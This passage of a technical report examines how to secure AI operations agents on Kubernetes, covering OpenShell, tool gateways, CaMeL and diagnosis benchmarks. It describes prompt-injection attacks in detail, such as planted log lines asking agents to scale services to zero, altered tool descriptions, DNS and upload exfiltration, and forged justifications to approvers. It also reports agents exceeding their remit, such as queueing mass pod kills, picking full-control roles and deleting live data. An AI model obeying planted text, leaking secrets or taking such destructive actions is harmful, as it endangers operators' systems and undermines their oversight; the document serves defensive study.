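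DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, can leak data without the agent connecting to the attacker's server. The attacker has the agent look up a name such as `cGFzc3dvcmQ.attacker.example`, whose first part is an encoded password. A resolver forwards the query to the name server for `attacker.example`, where the attacker reads it. The red team's sandboxing guidance recommends allowing only trusted resolvers, but these may forward the query too. OpenShell sends DNS queries to the supervisor, where they wait for a policy decision, so a strict policy should block names that no rule permits. A wildcard rule is riskier if outsiders can run name servers under the domain it covers.

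The third route is any service that accepts uploads. OpenShell's built-in GitHub profile allows `read-write` access to GitHub's API, so a compromised agent could paste passwords into an issue in a public repository. A token with narrow permissions may not prevent this, because the attacker can plant their own token, as with the model provider.

A path rule like the one for the runbooks would block the upload only if no other rule allows it. OpenShell adds a provider's rules to the administrator's own and keeps them separate. If an administrator writes a read-only rule for `api.github.com` and also attaches the built-in profile, the profile's write access probably still works. A custom profile containing the narrow rule is safer.

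An agent handling an incident may need to reach a destination that nobody anticipated, such as a vendor's status page. OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to an operator, who can approve it. Stevens (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks drive Red Hat and Nvidia's OpenShell*, reports that a policy advisor asks the agent to justify the request in plain language. If the agent is compromised, the attacker writes that justification, which could be as convincing as the false diagnoses in the AIOpsDoom experiments.

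OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to work out what a proposed rule would allow. It flags changes such as access to a new host with a credential, a new HTTP method or a route to a cloud metadata service, and any flag prevents automatic approval. These checks don't depend on the agent's explanation. But an agent can send stolen data to a host without using a credential there, so administrators should test whether the prover also flags new hosts reached without one before they rely on automatic approval.

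### Using a token without seeing it

An administrator could hide the agent's Kubernetes token in the same way. The agent would have a placeholder, and the supervisor would insert the token into requests to the API server. In the three-tenant example, this would stop some attacks but not others.

| What the attacker tries | Token in the agent's pod | Token held by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the token and use it from another machine | Works while the token is valid | Fails, because the agent has only a placeholder |
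| Redirect `kubectl` to the attacker's server to collect the token | Works if the network permits the connection | Fails, because the server is not a permitted destination and the request contains only a placeholder |
| List the Secrets in `payments` | Works if RBAC allows it | Works if RBAC and the supervisor's path rules both allow it |
| Replace the checkout program, using permission to restart it | Works unless an admission policy stops it | Works unless an admission policy stops it |

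In the third attack, the API server is a permitted destination, so the supervisor adds the real token to the agent's request. The attacker gets the passwords without seeing the token.

Path rules can narrow this. For example, a rule could let the agent read pods and logs in `payments` but not Secrets, which would help if the RBAC role were too broad. But OpenShell's rules for ordinary web APIs match only the method, path and query, which contain much the same information RBAC already checks. Like RBAC, they can't distinguish a restart of the checkout service from a takeover, so the `restart-only` admission policy is still necessary.

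Hiding the token is still useful because the attacker can then act only through the sandbox, and deleting the sandbox ends the access. A copied token would keep working until it expired or someone revoked it.

This design doesn't fit client certificates, which some kubeconfigs use instead of tokens to identify an engineer. The agent then needs the certificate's private key to make its own encrypted connection, and the administrator has to use `tls: skip`, which turns off both credential insertion and path rules. The administrator should create a ServiceAccount token for the agent instead.

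For most operations agents, it seems simpler to keep the Kubernetes token in a tool server and allow the agent to connect only to that server. NVIDIA's product page describes MCP traffic rules that can allow reads and block writes through the same service. A rule like this could have stopped the direct call to the hidden delete tool in Flux159's server, because the supervisor's check doesn't depend on the tool server's code. The rule would not have stopped a harmful request that used a permitted tool.

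### The move to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation

NVIDIA donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes, at KubeCon in Salt Lake City in November 2026. ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* explains that this puts the project under the control of its community and the organisations that use it. NVIDIA and Google also plan to integrate OpenShell with Agent Substrate, where a supervisor that checks each agent's traffic could partly make up for the placements that admission policies can't check.

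Red Hat builds OpenShell images for its own AI platform and describes itself and NVIDIA as the project's leading contributors. Stevens quotes Derek Carr, a Red Hat engineer, as saying that NVIDIA approached Red Hat because both companies were seeing the same problems. A Russian-language news report, *Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026), says that more than 100 organisations have adopted OpenShell and that contributors have made over 10,000 code changes. Those numbers suggest that the project is active, but they don't measure how well it resists an attacker.

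### Enforcement on a separate network card

OpenShell's supervisor still depends on the kernel of the node it runs on. NVIDIA offers another layer, Sentry, that runs on a BlueField data processing unit (a network card with its own processors). An attacker who takes over the node's operating system does not automatically control the card.

ServerNews' *Red Hat и NVIDIA расширили партнёрство для обеспечения безопасности ИИ-агентов* describes DOCA Argus, software on the card that reads parts of the server's memory to see which processes are running, which files they use and which connections they have open. When it detects a threat, it can trigger network rules on the card that isolate the workload. This would be valuable after a container escape, when the attacker might turn off monitoring on the node. However, an attacker who controls the kernel might be able to falsify the memory that Argus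 reads.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry stops a straying agent within milliseconds and lets a system run up to 20% more agents, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026). GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX* relays NVIDIA's claims that the related storage platform detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than similar existing products and enforces policy at up to 800 gigabits per second. These are all NVIDIA's own figures, not outside measurements. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted in September that NVIDIA had given few details about what containment in milliseconds means. It also reported that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers, while OpenShell runs on ordinary x86 and Arm processors.

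Isolating an agent quickly helps only after the attack is detected. When a compromised agent lists the Secrets in `payments`, its usual process sends a valid request to a permitted address, so the process, its files and its connections may all look normal. NVIDIA also advertises inspection of the agent's reasoning, which might reveal such a request. But this inspection would have to detect the attack from text, and the commercial filters in the LogJack tests missed nearly every planted command.

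## A reference architecture that mediates every action

OpenShell hides credentials from the agent but still lets it contact approved services directly. In Podala Narasimha's reference architecture for operations agents, the agent's pods have no network route to the API server. Every action goes through a gateway to a tool server, which holds the credentials. The paper is a design study and reports no measurements of attack success rates or overhead. Readers can still compare its example policies with its claims, and other researchers have measured systems with similar parts.

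### The threat model and the seven layers

In the paper's threat model, an attacker may plant text that the agent reads, take over a tool server, influence code that the agent writes, or be an employee who uses the agent to exceed their own permissions. The model also covers an agent that does damage by mistake. The gateway is trusted, as are the control plane and the rest of the infrastructure.

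The defences form seven layers:

1. Identity: each agent and each type of tool server has its own ServiceAccount.
2. Authorization and admission: the API server applies RBAC and admission policies.
3. Execution isolation: generated code runs in gVisor or Kata sandboxes.
4. Network: agents can reach only DNS, the gateway and their model.
5. Tool mediation: the gateway checks and logs every tool call.
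6. Data and secrets: tool servers keep credentials out of the model's context, and a separate agent reads untrusted text.
7. Detection: monitoring raises alarms, and a rehearsed kill switch disables the agent.

Approvals, spending limits and rules about autonomy apply across all seven layers. Earlier sections covered most of the first four, so this section mainly adds the gateway and the separate reader.

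### From an alert to an approved restart

The paper follows one incident, in which an alert reports a high error rate for `checkout` in the `prod-payments` namespace:

1. An agent called the planner receives the alert.
2. The planner asks a second agent, the reader, to summarise recent logs and metrics. The gateway lets the reader query `prod-payments`, and the reader returns a structured summary, marked as quoted data.
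3. The planner proposes restarting `checkout`. The gateway's policy requires approval for restarts in production, so the gateway holds the call.
4. An on-call engineer approves that exact call, and the gateway forwards it to the Kubernetes tool server.
5. The tool server sends the request to the API server, which checks it against RBAC and the admission policies.
6. Each step leaves a record in a single trace, from the alert to the API server's audit log.

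Neither agent ever holds a Kubernetes token, and the walkthrough doesn't specify whose permissions apply when an alert makes the request.

### A log line that asks for zero replicas

In the paper's first attack, someone who controls a workload in `prod-payments` writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling `checkout` to zero. Podala Narasimha concludes that the attack must defeat three independent enforcement points, but the published policies support a weaker conclusion.

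| Point | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Reader and planner | The planner sees the instruction as quoted text and may ignore it |
| Gateway policy | Refuses a scaling call with zero replicas |
| Tool server's RBAC role | Refuses only if the role doesn't permit scaling |
| Admission policy | Lets the request through because of the matching error described earlier; a corrected policy would refuse it |
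| Monitoring | Raises an alert after a cluster of refusals |

Quoting the log text doesn't meet the paper's standard of assuming a compromised agent, because it relies on the model to ignore the instruction. Only the gateway is certain to refuse the request until someone corrects the admission policy, after which the API server is certain to refuse it too.

If the attacker asked for one replica instead of zero, only the engineer's approval would stand in the way.

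### Rules on tool arguments

A list of permitted tools can't prevent this attack, because scaling to five replicas and scaling to zero use the same tool. The gateway therefore sends the tool's name and arguments, and the identities of the agent and user, to a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent (OPA).

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a gateway that checks the type of each action and how it combines with earlier ones, but not its detailed arguments. On a standard set of simulated attacks, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attempts to do direct harm. The harmful calls it let through used tools and actions that the agent was allowed to use.

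Podala Narasimha's example policy does check arguments, but it has several gaps:

- The rule against zero replicas compares the argument with the number 0. OPA doesn't treat the text `"0"` as equal to that number, so if the tool server accepts both, the attacker can turn an outright refusal into a request for approval.
- Metrics queries must name a permitted namespace, but the query itself is a separate argument that the policy doesn't inspect. Unless the tool server adds its own filter, the query can ask for another team's metrics.
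- The policy lists a tool for cordoning a node, which stops Kubernetes from placing new pods there. Nodes don't belong to a namespace, but the policy requires one, so it refuses every normal cordon request. If the tool tolerates extra arguments, an attacker could add `prod-payments` and get as far as the approval step, for a node that every tenant may use.

A strict schema for each tool would fix the first gap and the extra argument in the last. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a similar gateway that converts arguments to a standard form before OPA checks them, but its policy doesn't cover uncatalogued tools. Podala Narasimha's policy is safer because it denies any tool it has no rule for.

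### The autonomy tiers and the example policy

The paper sorts tools into three tiers. "Observe" tools read, "propose" tools prepare a change for someone to review, and "act" tools change the cluster directly. A table sets how much freedom each tier gets in development, staging and production, with a separate row for deletion. The example policy doesn't implement the whole table.

| Tools | Autonomy table | Example gateway policy |
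|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic everywhere | Automatic in the agent's namespaces |
| Propose | Automatic everywhere | Pull requests automatic for approved repositories; no rule for dry runs, so refused |
| Act | Automatic in development, notification in staging, approval in production | Approval in namespaces whose names start with `prod-`; refused everywhere else |
| Delete | Approval in development and staging, refused in production | No rule, so refused everywhere |

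The mismatch matters most for the "act" tools. An agent can ask to restart `checkout` in production but can't restart a test copy in development, even though the table gives it full freedom there. This errs on the side of safety, but it would stop a team from trying out the agent where mistakes do little harm. It would also disable repairs in a cluster whose production namespace is just called `payments`.

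One more rule would restore the freedom in development:

```rego
decision := {"allow": true, "approval": false} if {
  startswith(input.args.namespace, "dev-")
  input.tool in disruptive
  in_scope
  count(deny) == 0
}
```

The policy names development explicitly because a rule for everything that isn't `prod-` would let the agent restart services in `payments` without approval. The policy also needs a way to tell the gateway to send a notification for staging, since its output contains only "allow" and "approval".

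The paper's architecture also limits how many changes an agent can make, which matters even without an attacker. In one scenario, an agent keeps restarting a service that is failing because of its database. A limit on changes to each object stops the loop, and a person takes over the incident.

Editing such limits requires care, as this example adapted from *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows. Suppose a policy's first rule allows one restart of `cart`, its second allows one restart of `checkout`, and each request uses up the first rule that fits. If an administrator widens the first rule to cover both services, restarting `checkout` uses up that rule. The agent can then no longer restart `cart`, but it can restart `checkout` again. *Agenra* includes a tool that checks for such problems. In a set of 51 policy changes written for the test, the tool certified all 21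 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one.

### Changes through pull requests

Podala Narasimha recommends giving every "act" tool a "propose" alternative, usually a pull request. Many teams keep their cluster's intended configuration in a Git repository, and a program such as Argo CD or Flux applies whatever is on the main branch. The agent opens a pull request with its change, an engineer reviews and merges it, and the program applies it. The team gets a full record of the change and an easy way to undo it.

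Pull requests suit lasting changes, such as a higher memory limit, better than urgent ones. They also bypass some of the other checks. The gateway's policy checks a pull request's repository but not its contents, so a compromised agent can propose zero replicas without approval. After a merge, Argo CD makes the change under its own account, which an admission policy for agents and tool servers doesn't cover. The reviewer is then the main safeguard, and may be reading a false diagnosis as convincing as those in the AIOpsDoom experiments. A second admission policy for Argo CD's account could block the worst changes, such as scaling a production service to zero.

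Many repositories also run automated tests as soon as a pull request opens, which can execute the attacker's code before anyone reviews it. Those tests shouldn't have access to credentials. The repository should also cancel an approval if the agent changes the branch afterwards.

### Pinned tool descriptions

A model chooses tools based on their descriptions, so whoever writes a description can plant instructions in it. When an administrator approves a tool server, the gateway records a hash of each tool's description and argument schema. If either later changes, the gateway blocks the server until someone reviews it. The gateway also rejects tools with confusingly similar names.

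In the paper's example, a third-party server approved months earlier changes a tool's description to request a configuration secret. The hash no longer matches, so the gateway quarantines the server. But the hash covers only the description, so the server can still change what the tool does or plant instructions in its results without being caught by this check. For servers that run inside the cluster, signed images with fixed digests limit changes to what a tool does, but an outside company can change its own service at any time.

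The number of tool descriptions the model sees may also matter. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways, some of which give the model every tool at once, while others make it search for the tools it needs. Indirect attacks had substantially lower success rates on the gateways that use search, almost entirely because malicious tools were less effective. Agentgateway, the open-source gateway that Podala Narasimha suggests, shows every tool by default. An agent with a dozen approved tools probably doesn't need search, but the benchmark's results are a good reason to keep the list short.

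### Approval for one exact call

In the reference architecture, an approval applies to a hash of the tool's name and arguments, and it expires. A compromised agent therefore can't get approval to restart `checkout` and use that approval to restart something else. *Agenra* also makes each approval valid for one attempt and uses it up before the tool runs. If the call fails, the agent has to ask again, which is inconvenient but prevents a second restart when the first one worked and only the reply got lost.

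The hash doesn't cover the state of the cluster. If someone changes the `checkout` Deployment while the request awaits approval, the approved restart will run the new version. The tool server can include the Deployment's version number in its request, and the API server will reject the request if the number has changed. Routine status updates also change that number, so a crashing service might need several approvals.

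The description an engineer reads before approving a call matters as much as what the approval covers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that the gateway should write the approval request from the actual call, because a compromised agent can describe a harmful call as harmless. In the paper's tests, 15 language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't show how often an engineer would notice an attack.

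Podala Narasimha's gateway shows the exact arguments and a preview of the change, which meets most of this requirement. It also shows a rationale, which presumably comes from the agent. That text should be clearly marked as untrusted or left out.

Even accurate requests can wear an approver down. In tests with a simulated human approver, between 45% and 60% of attacks still succeeded against Kodathala and colleagues' system when an agent sent many requests. A gateway should therefore limit how many requests an agent can have waiting for approval.

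### The reader, the planner and CaMeL

The reader's tools are all read-only, and the planner, which proposes changes, never sees raw logs. Podala Narasimha takes this separation from CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one privileged and one quarantined.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tools' descriptions but no untrusted data. It writes a complete Python program for the task before any tool runs. For a stuck service, a simplified program might be:

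```python
logs = get_logs("prod-payments", "checkout")
stuck = ask_quarantined_model("Do these logs show a deadlock?", logs)
if stuck:
    restart("prod-payments", "checkout")
```

An interpreter runs the program and stores the logs in a variable that the privileged model never reads. The quarantined model, which has no tools, answers the question. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can check a security policy before every tool call.

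An attacker who can write to the logs can make the quarantined model answer yes and cause an unnecessary restart. But the attacker can't scale the service to zero, because the program contains no such step. The interpreter enforces this limit, so it doesn't depend on either model resisting an injection.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran standard injection attacks on teams of agents that handle email, banking, travel and chat. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The benefit depended heavily on the model. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, so stronger ones might have got through.

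On another benchmark, made up of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off CaMeL's optional security policies in all their tests.

With the policies on, it can complete far fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% from the original evaluation on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks. Later tests by other researchers found lower rates:

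- *Kairos* (2026) reports 40.4% for CaMeL with GPT-4.1, with attacks succeeding 0.4% of the time. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy but lets the model plan as it goes, completed 82.1% of tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 5.4% of the time.
- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that all 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL failed, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.
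- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 37.5% on a smaller set of tasks once the policies were on.

These figures come from different models and set-ups, so they don't give a single measure of the trade-off. They suggest that CaMeL is among the strongest and most restrictive defences against injection.

None of these tests involved diagnosing a cluster, a task CaMeL may be poorly suited to. An engineer often can't choose the second step until they have read the first log. A program written in advance needs a branch for each likely cause, and it won't have one for an unfamiliar fault.

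### How a summary carries an instruction

Putting the reader and planner in separate pods separates their permissions, but it doesn't reproduce CaMeL's guarantee. CaMeL's planner never sees text that an attacker may have influenced. In the Kubernetes version, the planner reads the reader's summary before deciding what to do. If the summary repeats the instruction to scale `checkout` to zero, the planner may follow it.

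Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a system where every agent used CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize some job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sent notifications. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

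Their solution splits each request between agents into trusted instructions and data that the receiving planner can refer to by name but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction built from a tool's output. With this change, every attack in the benchmark failed, and the average completion rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

A simpler option for the Kubernetes design is to have the reader fill in a form. The fields could include a cause from a fixed list, an error count, a start time and the name of a known service. The gateway would reject anything else, and the full summary would go only to the engineer. An attacker could still choose a false cause, but couldn't write the planner a new instruction. Faults that don't fit the form would have to go to a person.

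*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, SEAgent, which labels agents, tools and databases and tracks the flow of data between them. A rule could then block a production change, or require approval for it, if the planner has received anything derived from logs. All the benchmark attacks on SEAgent failed, with little loss in completed tasks. But an operations agent reads logs before almost every repair, so a rule based on logs would often trigger.

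### Whether the layers are independent

Podala Narasimha's design puts at least one main control for every threat outside the agent. But the layers are less independent than they appear in the diagram, because the gateway enforces so many of them. It runs the tool policy, holds calls for approval, applies rate limits, checks tool descriptions, exchanges tokens and logs calls. One serious flaw in the gateway could defeat all of these controls.

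| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What can still refuse a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's pod | Propose any tool call | The gateway, the tool server's role and admission policies |
| The gateway | Send any call to a tool server, skip approval and falsify the gateway's log | The tool server's role and admission policies |
| The Kubernetes tool server | Use its token to send requests straight to the API server | The token's role and admission policies |

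In the last two rows, everything depends on the API server. The flaws in Flux159's tool server show that the third row is realistic.

In a shared cluster, each tenant should therefore have its own agent and its own Kubernetes tool server, so that the API server can enforce the boundary between tenants even if the gateway fails. A separate account for reading logs would keep the token with write access away from the program that handles attackers' text.

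Approvals could also remain partly trustworthy if the gateway were compromised. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, the approver's phone signs the exact call, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If a tool server checked the signature before acting, the gateway couldn't forge an approval. But a compromised gateway could still show the approver one call and ask the phone to sign another.

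Podala Narasimha sensibly proposes turning off the upper layers one at a time to test whether the next one down still stops the attack. Running this test on the scale-to-zero example would have exposed the mistake in the admission policy.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a central gateway as a single point of failure. If the gateway goes down during an incident, the agent can't read or repair anything, so engineers need a way into the cluster that doesn't depend on it.

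### Similar systems with measurements

The test of Muruaga's gateway comes closest to assuming a compromised agent. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than relying on planted text to trigger it. The test covered 609 combinations of task and attack, again with office tools. Attempts to send data out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the setting, and never with it. The gateway cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that tampered with records or bookings from 90.5% to 12.1%.

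Most of the 18 attacks that still worked used the same type of action as the user's task. An operations agent would often face this problem, since a harmful restart looks just like a useful one.

The gateway stops data theft by forbidding certain combinations of actions in one session, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external message. The list of forbidden combinations has to be complete; in the simulated attacks described earlier, removing one pair raised the success rate for data theft from zero to 39.9%. An attacker can also evade the rule by splitting the two steps between sessions. In separate runs that measured useful work, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person approved the gateway's requests, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody did.

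In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) tested a more restrictive design on a real four-node Kubernetes cluster. The planner, which can be a language model or a set of fixed rules, may propose only four kinds of repair: add one replica, raise a CPU allowance slightly, evict one pod, or roll back a recent release. A separate controller checks the proposal and makes the change. The design needs no rule against scaling to zero because the planner cannot propose it.

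Even this small set handled some realistic faults. When the researchers released a faulty version of a service, ARBITER's rule-based planner rolled it back in all ten runs, taking about 80 seconds on average. Kubernetes' usual autoscaler either made more copies of the faulty version or did nothing. In another test, where the slow service was not the one that triggered the alert, Claude Sonnet picked the right service in all five runs.

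The controller rejected all 11 hostile or malformed proposals, including one to delete a namespace and one for 99 replicas. These proposals tested the controller's checks, but Habibi and Leon-Garcia did not plant instructions in anything the model read. ARBITER uses traces and resource metrics and ignores logs, which gives an attacker fewer places to write but hides faults that appear only in logs. An attacker who controlled the planner could propose rolling back a security fix. All changes required approval, but the test program approved every valid plan automatically, so the 80 seconds don't include an engineer's response time.

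The automatic checks take very little time. Muruaga's took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, not counting network delays. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports that a simple permission check added no more than 0.1 milliseconds to a file copy that took about 2.3. A check that calls a cloud service is slower, at about 53 milliseconds in *Before the Tool Call* (2026). That is still short compared with a call to a language model, and an engineer who has to wake up and read an approval request will take far longer.

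## A production agent and the cost of each restriction

InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes*, a 2026 article by Nik Kale, describes an agent that investigates incidents in production. It queries network telemetry, application logs, database metrics and security events, and can gradually gain permission to make repairs. The article gives running times and costs but no measured accuracy or repair rate, so evidence of how much each restriction reduces an agent's performance has to come mostly from benchmarks.

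### One Job per investigation

The team first ran the agent as a Deployment in which several investigations shared a pod. One that used too much memory disrupted the others, and one that hung while waiting for the model forced the team to recover the whole process. The team then moved each investigation into its own Kubernetes Job, an object that runs a pod until its task is finished:

1. A user requests an investigation. A back-end service checks the request, gives it an ID and creates a Job with its own processor and memory limits.
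2. The new pod uses its ServiceAccount token to log in to HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets. Vault gives it credentials that stop working when the investigation ends.
3. The agent queries its data sources and sends back results as it goes.
4. The Job ends, leaving a separate log for that investigation.

In the article's example, Kubernetes stops any investigation after 15 minutes. Starting a Job takes two to five seconds and an investigation takes at least 90, so running each investigation in its own Job adds little time. Each investigation also starts without leftover files or context, so one tenant's logs can't influence the investigation of the next tenant's incident, provided the agent keeps no memory elsewhere.

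A Job gives much less protection against an attacker who takes over the agent partway through. The pod holds credentials for four or five systems, and 15 minutes is plenty of time to use them. All investigations in the same phase also share one ServiceAccount, so a shared cluster would need a separate one for each tenant. The team says it would now give each investigation its own Vault identity, mainly to trace who used which credential.

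A complex investigation costs two to six dollars, most of it for the model. The article estimates $3,000 to $9,000 a month for 50 investigations a day, but that seems to be the cost if all 1,500 investigations in a month are complex. Model use for a simple one costs only 15 to 40 cents, so a normal mix should cost less.

### Four phases of trust

| Phase | What the agent may do | Requirements for the next phase |
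|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Read data; engineers check its diagnoses afterwards | 100 incidents in at least three domains, over 95% diagnosed correctly, no attempted unsafe action |
| Read-only assist | Show its diagnosis to the on-call engineer | 150 incidents, over 90% agreement from operators, over 80% accepted with minimal edits, nothing out of scope |
| Limited remediation | Make low-risk changes, such as restarting a pod, after approval | 100 approved repairs, over 99% successful, under 1% rolled back, over 95% of escalations correct, sign-off from two teams |
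| Autonomous | Resolve routine incidents alone and escalate the rest | None |

The agent drops back a phase if its accuracy over 30 days falls below 92%, if more than 2% of its repairs need rolling back, or if it acts outside its permitted scope.

The agent runs the same code in every phase. Promoting the agent changes its RBAC role, Vault policy and network rules, and engineers review that change like any other. These controls are much safer than a prompt telling the agent not to act, which some models in LogJack ignored.

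The last promotion is based on a small sample. With exactly 100 repairs, "over 99%" means no failures, but an agent that needed a rollback 2% of the time would still have a 13% chance of completing 100 repairs without one (0.98^100). The requirements also don't test the agent against an attacker. An agent could diagnose 100 genuine incidents and then obey the first forged log line, so a team should add forged logs to the shadow phase.

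The example permissions for limited remediation go well beyond restarting a pod, since they let the agent patch and delete pods and events. Patching a pod can replace its container image, as in the `checkout` takeover. Deleting events destroys records that engineers use to reconstruct an incident. The article doesn't explain what enforces the operator's approval. If only the agent's own code enforces it, a compromised agent can skip it, because its pod already holds the credentials.

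### How often agents diagnose and repair faults

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on diagnosing and repairing 90 faults in live Kubernetes systems, three times each. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) A language model scored each diagnosis against a checklist, and its verdicts matched an expert's in 95% of sampled cases. Programs then checked whether the system had recovered.

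The published rates make it possible to work out how diagnosis and repair overlapped. These figures are for runs without unrelated disturbances:

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis, repaired | Wrong diagnosis, repaired | Right diagnosis, not repaired | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 14.9% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 23.7% | 6.7% | 14.8% |
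| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 10.4% | 16.7% | 19.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 46.6% |

A read-only agent can't make the repairs in the first two columns, which account for 40% to 79% of runs. The loss is moderate in the first column, because an engineer gets the right diagnosis and only has to make the fix. In the second, the engineer would get a wrong diagnosis for a fault that the agent could have repaired. Some of those repairs came from matching a symptom to a familiar fix. In others, the agent tried a change, saw that the fault persisted and changed its approach, which a read-only agent can't do.

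In the third column, read-only access loses nothing and avoids a failed change.

Restricting an agent to read-only access could also make its diagnoses worse. Most tool calls in SREGym were read-only commands, and agents made about 19 to 28 of them before their first change. But the benchmark counts running a command inside a pod as a read, and such commands made up 7% to 8% of Codex's reads. Codex also started temporary containers to test network connections. A strict read-only role forbids both, and Clark and colleagues did not test how well the agents would perform without them.

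When unrelated pods restarted or the network dropped packets, as happens in real clusters, every agent's diagnostic accuracy fell, typically by about ten percentage points. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. On 13 problems involving failure types missing from older benchmarks, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in only 28.2% of runs. When a disk returned read errors, the agents blamed the application and never suggested checking the disk.

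More recent models are better at this work, but their repairs are often incomplete. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, none on managed Kubernetes. The best combination, Claude Code with Fable 5, passed every check in 78% of attempts. Across all combinations, agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up, though the last figure comes from only two tasks. An engineer may have to finish a repair that looks complete, which reduces the time the agent saves.

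Reports from production suggest that read-only help is valuable by itself. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, cites one agent that cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months and another that cut the time to find root causes by 25.8% across more than 3,000 incidents. Both figures come from the companies that built the agents. The second agent was 94.6% accurate, which would just miss InfoQ's requirement for leaving shadow mode, and every agent in SREGym would miss it by a wide margin.

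*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to August 2026. It likewise finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change systems.

### Damage without an attacker

An agent with infrastructure credentials can do serious damage by mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier that checks Claude Code's commands flagged these before they ran, so they did no damage. In another session, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

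Other mistakes got through both manual approval and the classifier. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found severe harm that the user had not asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. The rate across all sessions is presumably much lower.

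In InfraBench, one agent deleted live data from a Cassandra database, and another wiped a node to make it rejoin its cluster after a network fault. Gao and colleagues flagged five destructive or safety-bypassing commands in 515 recorded trials, but their review may have missed some.

Some agents did damage just by opening a database. In one task, agents had to recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes. Opening the database before copying that file could discard the data they needed, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. A read-only Kubernetes role would not prevent it if the agent could open the live files some other way, so the agent should work on a copy.

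### Budgets and circuit breakers

A budget limits how much an agent may do, and a circuit breaker stops it when something seems wrong. InfoQ's agent works in cycles of forming a theory, gathering evidence and evaluating it. The breaker stops a simple investigation after eight cycles and one that spans several domains after 15, or earlier if the number of cycles reaches twice the 95th percentile for successful investigations. The agent then hands its evidence to an engineer. This saves money and time on hopeless investigations, but it will also cut off a few that would have succeeded.

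*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an invented example in which a coding agent has an access budget, and every minute it holds a permission uses some of it. Reading a repository uses 1.5 units a minute, and reading and writing uses 12, rising to 14 in this case. The agent reads for six minutes to find a fault, then holds write access for six minutes to fix it, using 93 units in total. Requesting write access for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

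The same example includes a prompt injection that makes the agent request access to one private repository after another. A fixed ceiling on the agent's access stopped the data from leaking, but the budget did not. The same applies to a compromised operations agent, which can list a namespace's Secrets with one request that uses little of its budget. Budgets work better against slow or repetitive damage. For example, a limit of five pods per change would have stopped the attempt to change two thousand.

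### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

Agents often need several attempts to repair a fault, and each failed attempt can make things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let an agent try again only after undoing its previous attempt. STRATUS is the repair agent that also appears in the SREGym results. It measures the severity of a failure as a weighted sum:

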